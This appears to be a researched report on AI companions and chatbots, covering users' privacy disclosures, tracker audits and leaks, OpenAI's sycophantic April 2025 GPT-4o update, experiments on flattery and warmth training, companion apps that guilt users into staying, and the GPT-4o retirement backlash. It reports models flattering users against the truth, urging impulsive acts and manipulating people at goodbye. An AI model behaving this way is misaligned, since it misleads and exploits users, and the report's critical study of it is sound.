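Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed fifteen users of companion apps in February and March 2025, ten of whom mainly used Replika. They recruited them through an online research panel and a Replika forum on Reddit. Because they accepted only people who had used a companion in the past three months, they would have missed most people who had quit over privacy.

Participants talked to their companions about their mental and physical health, their families and their finances. They valued a listener that was always available and would not judge them, and they felt safe because a companion doesn't know their friends and cannot gossip. One found things easier to say to Replika "because she's just a bot". This is like the barrier effect Alipay hoped for, except that with a companion there is no audience.

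A companion's human manner also encouraged people to talk. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed like "the very intelligent box that I put information into". Another said a companion made it easy to overshare by mistake.

Because companions have memory, participants thought that telling them more would bring better conversations and more support, much as long-standing ChatGPT users got better caricatures. One participant began with basic facts and shared more as the companion came to seem more human. Someone who discloses gradually makes many small decisions to add one more detail, without ever having to decide whether to share everything at once.

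In 17 interviews for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), people in romantic relationships with AI said their boundaries loosened as their trust deepened. They generally saw an AI partner as less risky than a human one.

A chatbot can lead people to share more about themselves without seeming human. Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 people between June and August 2025, all of whom used ChatGPT and most of whom also used other general chatbots. Almost all, which the researchers define as 16 to 20 people, said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Some told it about grief or trauma. One participant said he could be more open with ChatGPT because it was a computer program and couldn't make him feel embarrassed, but another said she would be less open about her trauma if a chatbot felt fake.

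Participants also willingly explained their circumstances for a practical benefit, advice that fitted them, which is a reward effect. A few participants (at most five) assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would protect their information better, which is the plainest form of the misjudgement effect. One of them expected this of Flourish, a chatbot he saw as designed for empathy, but not of ChatGPT.

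### An experiment with a sympathetic chatbot

Interviews cannot show how much these people would have told a less comforting chatbot. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that behaved in one of four ways:

- The ordinary chatbot simply talked and rarely asked for personal details.
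- The blunt chatbot asked for them openly.
- The helpful chatbot answered the user's question before asking.
- The sympathetic chatbot also answered and asked, but it acknowledged the user's feelings, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The researchers then used software to search each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information and count the items. The software's results agreed well with those of a researcher who coded 60 of the conversations by hand.

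People told the sympathetic chatbot significantly more than the ordinary one. They told it significantly less than the blunt one or the helpful one, even though the three chatbots that sought personal information asked for it about equally often.

The sympathetic chatbot made participants more comfortable and more truthful. They rated it as less of a privacy risk than the blunt and helpful chatbots, and trusted it as much as the ordinary one. None reported discomfort with it, whereas people were uncomfortable in about a third of the conversations with the blunt chatbot. Zhan and colleagues checked answers against participants' records on the recruitment site and confirmed 40 cases of false information: 17 given to the helpful chatbot, 16 to the blunt one, four to the sympathetic one and three to the ordinary one.

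The count of items gives each one equal weight, so stating one's age adds as much as describing an illness. A user who gives their name, age and gender in reply to a blunt question can score three points, while a long account of a failing marriage might score one. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) uses a more suitable measure, sorting messages into those with sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content, those that mention the user without such content, and those that do not mention the user.

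The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's manner changes how risky people think it is. All the chatbots ran on the researchers' own university computers, and the blunt and sympathetic ones were both designed to collect personal information, yet people judged them differently. However, the sympathetic manner included a promise of confidentiality, so the experiment cannot show whether people lowered their guard because the chatbot was kind or because they believed the promise.

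The study also covered only a single conversation, with paid participants and models from 2024. People who use a companion for months may become more trusting or more wary than these participants.

Much of the effect seems to come from the conversation itself. Zhan and colleagues also tested an ordinary form that invited people to give personal details in exchange for a more personalised chat. Only 24% gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to one of the three data-seeking chatbots.

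### What users hold back

Chiu and Foote's participants trusted their companions more than the companies behind them. Four used fake names, four would not share photos, and one signed up with a separate email address. Others withheld their full names or social security numbers. Participants in the romantic relationship interviews also took care to protect their real identities.

These precautions rest on the idea that a conversation is harmless if it doesn't contain the user's name. One of Chiu and Foote's participants was happy to share any text because she thought nobody could trace it to her, but would not share her face. Her reasoning doesn't hold, because the company receives an email address or another login along with the text, and may pass information to other companies.

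### What apps and websites pass on

Many websites and apps contain trackers, pieces of code from other companies that report on what visitors do. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026. They created accounts, typed in prepared questions, and recorded everything the sites sent out. Trackers on 21 of the sites received the titles of conversations, and trackers on nine received the user's questions word for word.

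The leak comes from a standard tracking method, in which a tracker reads the title of a web page and sends it to the tracker's owner. On a news site, the title is usually a headline. A chatbot site creates a page for each conversation, with a title that summarises what the user asked, such as a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. Bekos and colleagues describe the capture of these titles as inadvertent, and they did not observe what the recipients did with them.

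On the role-play sites Character.AI and PolyBuzz, the title contains the character's name, so a tracker could learn, without seeing any messages, that someone is talking to a character presented as a boyfriend or a therapist. Character.AI sent the titles to Meta and the user's email address to Google. PolyBuzz sent both to Google, but in separate requests that contained nothing to link them. In iAsk's companion mode, Google received the title, the question and the email address.

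Using a fake name with a real email address would have given little protection in this test. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked conversations, 11 also sent the email address to a tracker, and on eight of these the same company received both. The researchers tested websites from one location in the United States and accepted all cookies, so results may differ for phone apps and more cautious users. Companies can fix the problem, as those behind ChatGPT and Grok did by removing the trackers involved before the second round of tests.

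Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's on Your Mind?*, instead examined 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching. They searched the apps' code for trackers and compared these with the ones each company named in its privacy policy. They also used 20 of the apps and recorded which trackers the apps contacted. The table gives the results for the nine companions and chatbots that they could run in full.

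| App | Trackers in the code | Of these, contacted in the test | Of these, named in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 21 | 13 | 0 |
| Replika | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Pi | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Yana | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Ash | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Rocky | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Wysa | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Youper | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noah | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these trackers only report crashes, which is much less worrying than advertising, but Talkie contacted eight advertising services. The method identifies the companies an app contacts but usually not what it sends them, so the table is not evidence that Talkie or Replika passed on conversations.

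The researchers found that one app, a coaching chatbot called Rocky, sent the text of its spoken messages to an Amazon voice service and stored the recordings under names that contained the spoken sentences. Rocky's policy mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis.

Some companies also give themselves broad rights over the data they collect. Rauh and colleagues studied five of the most popular companion apps in November 2025 and found that the makers of Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use data for "any purpose". Replika began with a long questionnaire about what the user wanted and mental health, and some entries in its companion's diary seemed to nudge users towards personal subjects. Linky suggested that users turn off their VPN, which hides where they are connecting from. According to Georgiou and colleagues, the company behind Pi uses conversations to train its models. Replika's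 developer rules out using conversations to train other companies' models, but trains its own safety software on anonymised parts of messages.

### Leaks

Several services have exposed conversations by failing to secure them. In October 2025 the news site Cybernews found that two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who could find it. The server held millions of intimate messages from more than 400,000 users, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025). It also held over 600,000 images and videos, and purchase records showing that some people had spent thousands of dollars on their virtual partners, as BetaNews reported in *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images*.

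Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app that connects users to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, had a larger leak. It exposed hundreds of millions of messages, according to *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* (Maiberg, 2026). Some users had asked the app how to kill themselves or had it write suicide notes. The security researcher who found the leak said he had accessed 300 million messages from over 25 million people, according to *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (Malwarebytes, 2026).

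In both cases, the people known to have read the data were researchers looking for security holes, and nobody has shown that criminals found it first. The breach of My Lovely AI, an "AI girlfriend" site, was worse because someone posted the data on a criminal forum. It affected over 100,000 users in April 2026, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. The files included email addresses and about 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of them tied to individual accounts, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users*.

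More leaks seem likely. In March 2026 the security company Oversecured reported flaws in several popular companion apps, including one that contained the private key to its developer's Google Cloud account (*That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book*). Oversecured sells security testing, so it has a reason to publicise such flaws.

A case from conventional therapy shows how much harm a leak can do. Criminals copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and demanded a ransom in 2020. Georgiou and colleagues recount that when Vastaamo refused to pay, the criminals released the records of about 36,000 patients and blackmailed many of them, and that a few patients took their own lives.

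### What chats reveal beyond the words

People can decide what to type, but they have less control over what others can work out from it. A woman who never names her job or town might complain that the ferry made her late for the night shift, the ward was short of staff, and the smell of coffee now makes her feel sick. A reader could guess that she is a nurse, lives near a ferry route and may be pregnant. Language models can make such guesses cheaply about millions of users. Zhan and colleagues cite research in which models including GPT-4 inferred people's location, income, age and sex.

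Long chat histories make it easier to infer private facts about a user because weak clues add up. If a condition affects 5% of users, and people who have it are twice as likely to make each of four ordinary remarks, then someone who makes all four has odds of 5/95 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or about 0.84 to 1, which is a 46% chance of having the condition. With seven such remarks, the chance is 87%. Real clues overlap, so the chance would rise more slowly in practice, but someone who talks to a companion every day gives it far more than seven remarks.

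Users may welcome these inferences when a chatbot makes them. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study felt "seen and understood" when a chatbot brought up reasons for his feelings that he had not mentioned, and said this would make him more willing to open up. A company with a record of the conversation could draw the same conclusions for its own purposes.

Simply using a companion can be revealing. An Android phone's advertising ID is the same in every app, so a tracker company with code in both a therapy app and a shopping app can tell that both are on the same phone. Georgiou and colleagues point out that an advertising network could use this to learn that someone is seeking mental health support, without reading any of their messages. They also cite a 2023 investigation in which 11 data brokers offered to sell information about Americans' mental health, some of it for as little as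 six cents a record, though nobody has traced such a record back to a companion app.

### Do users knowingly trade privacy for comfort?

Some users weigh what they give up against what they get. One of Chiu and Foote's participants had researched the privacy rules before she began. Another accepted that companies would use conversations to improve their AI, although past security breaches made him uneasy. In Cao and colleagues' study, the participants who explained their circumstances to get better advice knew what they were giving up and what they wanted in return.

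The audits weaken this account, because users often can't learn the terms even by reading the policy. Of the 20 apps that Georgiou and colleagues used, 18 listed half or fewer of their trackers in their policies, and Talkie listed none of its 21.

Other users misunderstand what they are giving up. Georgiou and colleagues describe a study by Kwesi and colleagues, who interviewed 21 people who used general chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that protections like those of American health privacy law covered what they said. Interviewees regarded emotional disclosures as less sensitive than financial details or their location, which may explain why people withhold their names and then describe a breakdown in full. They also took humanlike empathy as a sign of humanlike accountability. The chatbot's manner probably contributed to that mistake, but a person could misunderstand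 health privacy law however a chatbot talks to her.

Others know something about the terms but feel unable to change them. Chiu and Foote's participants felt in control of what they typed but not of what happened to it afterwards, and one assumed the company would keep a copy of anything he deleted. In the Reddit posts analysed in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026), people described a general sense of being watched and had trouble deleting their data or moving elsewhere. Most of Cao and colleagues' participants did nothing to protect their privacy when a chatbot was empathic, although some had raised privacy concerns before the interviewers mentioned the subject.

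Small interview studies cannot show how common each attitude is, and one person may hold several at once. An experiment could separate these attitudes by telling a random half of a companion app's users which companies receive their data, though nobody has published one. Users who had made an informed trade would share as much as before, and those who had misjudged the risk would share less. Resigned users would also share as much as before, but would rate the risk as high.

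Its results might depend on how long people had been using the app. Several of Chiu and Foote's participants worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it holding too many. People in the romantic relationship interviews wanted to keep their shared memories even after a breakup. A new user who dislikes the terms can choose not to start, but after a year she can protect herself fully only by deleting a companion she has become attached to. Deleting it would not bring back data that trackers had already received.

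## How do users' feelings decide which features companies ship?

Companies decide what to release partly by measuring how users react, and a feature that comforts or flatters people can score well even if it harms some of them. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of the truth. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then publicly explained how it had passed testing.

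### From candidate model to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps the company followed at the time:

1. Engineers train a candidate. They start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, train it on examples of good answers, and then have it write answers that they score. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores, called reward signals, reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.
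2. They test the candidate on fixed sets of questions that cover maths, coding and its manner in conversation.
3. Experienced staff chat with it to see whether anything feels wrong. They call this a "vibe check".
4. Safety testers look mainly for harm that a malicious user could do with it. They also check its answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide.
5. A small number of users try the candidate in an A/B test. OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use ChatGPT.
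6. The company weighs the results and decides whether to launch.

Users' pleasure counts in training and again in testing. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge the model. A model trained partly to win thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, even if its answers are no better.

Companies can weigh a harm when deciding what to ship only if someone thinks to look for it. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but in April 2025 its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. User ratings are unlikely to catch what such a test would miss. A user who quits her job because a chatbot praised her business plan may regret it a year later, but she probably won't go back to the old conversation to give it a thumbs-down.

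### A test that the harmful version wins

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on 100,000 people each. Version B is more flattering than version A, and 51% of its users come back the next day, compared with 50% for A. Version B also triggers a mental health crisis in a few vulnerable users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or 70 in every 100,000. That figure does not show that ChatGPT caused the signs. Suppose that this is the starting rate and that version B raises it by a fifth, to 84 in every 100,000.

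| Measure | Version A | Version B | Gap | Typical gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 50,000 | 51,000 | 1,000 | About 220 |
| Users in crisis | 70 | 84 | 14 | About 12 |

The gain in return visits is more than four times the gap that chance alone would typically produce, so the company can be confident that it is real. The rise in crises is close to what chance alone would produce, so an analyst would report no significant difference, and version B wins the test. If the company then gives version B to 800 million people, roughly the number who were using ChatGPT each week in late 2025, 112,000 more of them will have a crisis.

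The company needs about 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the extra visits, and more than 600,000 for the same chance of detecting the extra crises.

A two-week test would miss a harm that takes three months to develop, no matter how many users it included. It would also miss crises if the company wasn't counting them. In the spring of 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. A company that measures return visits can even mistake a harm for a gain, because someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day while losing touch with reality looks like a loyal user.

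### The April 2025 update

Return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by the time of the update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* that tracking use was controversial when the company began doing it in early 2023, because some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

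For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

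Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. On either account, the company followed a favourable measurement despite unease that nobody had put into numbers.

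OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

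The company admitted in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account a few days later, it added that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, including the new signal from users' ratings and improvements to memory. It said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Oddly, people in the test liked HH while people outside it complained loudly. People who complain on social media may differ from the average user, or users may enjoy flattery in a single answer but tire of it over a weekend. OpenAI's account includes no figures from the test, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Either way, users' approval helped to get the update released, and their annoyance got it withdrawn faster than any safety test did.

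The rollback did not remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to its late March version, known as GG, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG stayed the default for months.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases illustrate the possible harm, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

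### Do people prefer flattery?

One bad update might be an accident of how one company mixed its training signals. Experiments suggest that the preference behind it is widespread.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

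The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and the others got one instructed to treat it as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

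Participants seem to have had trouble noticing the flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. This is a kind of misjudgement effect, though people misjudged the risk of bad advice rather than the risk of losing privacy.

The researchers compared the flattering chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer flattery to disapproval, but not that they would prefer it to an adviser who sympathises and also mentions the other side. It also recorded only whether people thought they would come back. In OpenAI's test of HH, users did return more often, according to the employees.

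Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models that included GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4o from before the April update. The 51% therefore describes ordinary models of that period rather than one notorious release. All of the models are now old, so the figure may not hold for the chatbots people use today.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

A company might hope to keep a chatbot's friendly tone and leave out the false agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether the two can be separated. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' answers in a warmer style meant to keep the same content, and trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm models questions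 with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common myths and conspiracy theories.

Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points across all the questions, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models call the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response".

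Retraining a model in any style might damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models to be cold and concise. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Something about the warm style, rather than retraining itself, therefore seems to cause the errors.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematical reasoning, except for the smallest model, which did worse on knowledge. A company that relied on such tests in the second step of a release would see no problem. The errors were most common with sad or mistaken users, who turn up in conversations with companions but not in standard test questions.

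Cheng and colleagues found, by contrast, that changing only how friendly the advice sounded did not affect how people judged their quarrels. The two results are compatible, because friendly wording may do little damage if the content stays fixed, but training a model to sound friendly seems to change the content as well.

### When users say goodbye

Return visits and time spent can rise without anyone enjoying the product more. Companion apps are a clear example, because people who treat a chatbot as company often tell it they are leaving.

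For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), the researchers had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. The "user" said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classed the app's reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Goodbyes that received a manipulative reply |
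|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37%. Flourish, the exception, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose. At the time, it sold no premium extras and carried no adverts. The contrast fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but one app is not enough to establish it. The audit also does not show that anyone at the other companies wrote or chose these replies. A model trained on dramatic dialogue might produce them without being designed to, and a company that tracked how long users spent in its app would have little reason to remove them.

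To test whether manipulative replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective manipulative reply, in which the chatbot begged the user not to leave, kept people for 42 seconds.

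Users stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply made them curious, while some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite even when the chatbot pretended to grab their arm.

A company that judged these replies by time spent or messages sent would count every one as an improvement and would notice the harm later, if at all. In another experiment, people who received manipulative replies were more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The results also make return visits harder to interpret, since use can rise because of comfort, usefulness, curiosity or irritation.

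### Taking GPT-4o away

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out on his blog that ordinary users got no advance notice.

GPT-5 was safer than the older model in some important ways. It flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. When psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media compared the two models that October, they found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

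Many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, which described how GPT-4o had helped its author through anxiety and depression with a warmth that "felt... human". Within days, Altman promised to bring the model back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that it was in the menu for all paying users by 12 August, and that Altman said there would be "plenty of notice" if it were ever removed again.

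Comfort was only one reason for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o in the nine days from 6 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, 13% described depending on it for work, and around 6% did both. Many of the angriest posts were about losing the choice of model, including one from a user who wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write for effect on social media, so the shares describe the protesters and not ChatGPT's users as a whole. Wu studied 61,846 posts over a longer period and also found a mix of practical, emotional and political complaints.

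After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed in September that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. People who had fought to keep GPT-4o for these conversations could therefore lose it partway through one, which became a new complaint.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. The company's reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people, and that newer models now had more of its warmth. That percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and most users do not pay. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition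 to save it, and that one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband. Small also notes that several wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI mention GPT-4o.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update after three days and met little resistance. In August it removed a model that had been the default for 451 days, and reversed its decision within a week. In April, users got back a familiar version of the same model, but time also matters, because people can grow attached to a chatbot they confide in, as companion users do, and after a year they have more to lose.

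This is a problem for safety because rare and slow harms take time to appear, and users grow more attached in the meantime. A company is therefore likely to have its best evidence against a comforting feature when removing it will upset the most people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. Replika had the same experience in 2023, when it removed erotic role play and some users reacted as if their companion had died, according to research that Lai reviews.

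Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement by 190 days but did not prevent it. The protests also influenced later models. According to OpenAI, feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### Can comfort bring in new powers?

A company can release a pleasing change and a new capability together, and users who come for one accept both. The April update combined changes to how GPT-4o used people's ratings with improvements to its memory. The A/B test compared the whole update with the old version, so a capability could have passed because users liked the flattery.

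Companion users expected memory to give them more support, but memory can also help a chatbot flatter them more precisely. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

People may also welcome voice for the company it offers. The voice mode that OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024 sighed, paused for breath and sounded flirtatious. Outside testers thanked it more often than they thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these reactions led OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 users and run a month-long study of 981 people. Voice made no difference to users' wellbeing. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

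That result counts against the idea that a humanlike voice is harmful in itself. It is also a reason for caution about using daily visits as a measure of success, though it doesn't show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use ChatGPT more.

The goodbye experiment suggests why a company might want a chatbot that messages users first. A single well-aimed message kept people in the app for an extra minute or more after they had decided to leave, and a chatbot that can start conversations could send such a message at any hour. Some people would welcome it, as they would a text from a friend. But the experiment tested only replies to people who were still in the app, so it is weak evidence about how they would respond to a message the next morning.

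Much of the appeal of assistants that shop or send email may be practical, so the popularity of Alipay's AI payment product, for example, is not evidence that people accepted a new AI power for the sake of comfort.

Comfort could still affect how much authority people give such assistants. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who talked to a flattering chatbot rated it 6 to 8% higher on capability and reliability, although flattery is no evidence of either. People who trust an assistant more because it flatters them might be more willing to give it their bank details. A company could test this by offering warm and plain versions of the same shopping assistant and counting how many users of each connect an account.

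### The companies' reply

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return, since returning shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This defence is partly reasonable. People do abandon products that waste their time, and a chatbot that is rude to someone in distress is a worse product. Many of those who wanted GPT-4o back had used it for creative work. But people also return for bad reasons, so return visits cannot show that the engagement is healthy.

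OpenAI's second answer is that it has changed its tests. In May 2025 it promised to add sycophancy to its release checks, block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models early.

GPT-5 is the best evidence that the promise had some effect, because outside experts found it safer and OpenAI released it even though it was less flattering. The company also kept some protections when users objected. Fortune reported that GPT-5.2 had additional guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship people had formed with GPT-4o.

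Commercial pressure continued, however. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again.

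OpenAI's 2026 documents put more emphasis on how ChatGPT feels to use. In its January notice about retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI lists controls for warmth and enthusiasm and promises fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". The notice does not mention sycophancy, although one would not expect test results there. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3 Instant as an update to tone, relevance and conversational flow that "directly reflects user feedback". They add that such problems do not always show up in benchmarks, which was also true of the flattery in April 2025.

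Letting users choose a tone is better than imposing one flattering default on everyone, and it answers the protesters' complaint about losing their choice. But choosing a friendly tone may still make the model less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues found signs that instructing a model to be warmer, with no extra training, can also reduce its accuracy. A user who picks a friendly style would have no reason to expect more mistakes.

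## Are these users making a mistake?

The people who persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o knew the model well and wanted it back. An economist reasoning from revealed preference would take that choice seriously, because people who pick a product over the alternatives presumably expect to be better off with it. Critics reply that users may not know the product's terms, may be unable to stop using it, or may be harming others with it.

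### The case for respecting the choice

Users have information that outsiders lack. For example, a widower who talks to Replika every evening knows whether he feels better afterwards. Company and pleasure are also benefits in themselves. The therapist in TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful* takes this view of AI companions.

Outsiders have a poor record of judging other people's pleasures. Eighteenth-century moralists warned that novels would corrupt young women, and in 1954 American senators held hearings on whether comic books caused delinquency. But critics were right about cigarettes, so this record is a reason to ask for evidence of harm rather than assume there is none.

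Some experiments suggest that AI companions reduce loneliness, as their users hope. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after different activities. Talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another of their experiments, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

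Researchers also compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a more basic chatbot. Feeling heard explained people's relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill did, so comfort seems to be much of what users gain. People also underestimated how much a companion would help, so some who avoid companions may be making a mistake.

### Does the relief last?

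Longer trials have been less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend" and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

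In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, so it rules out a large benefit or harm but not a modest one.

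These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, told 404 Media that people feel better if researchers ask them right after a chat. A companion may therefore relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely in general. The people in these trials also used a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Those who seek out a companion may gain or lose more from it.

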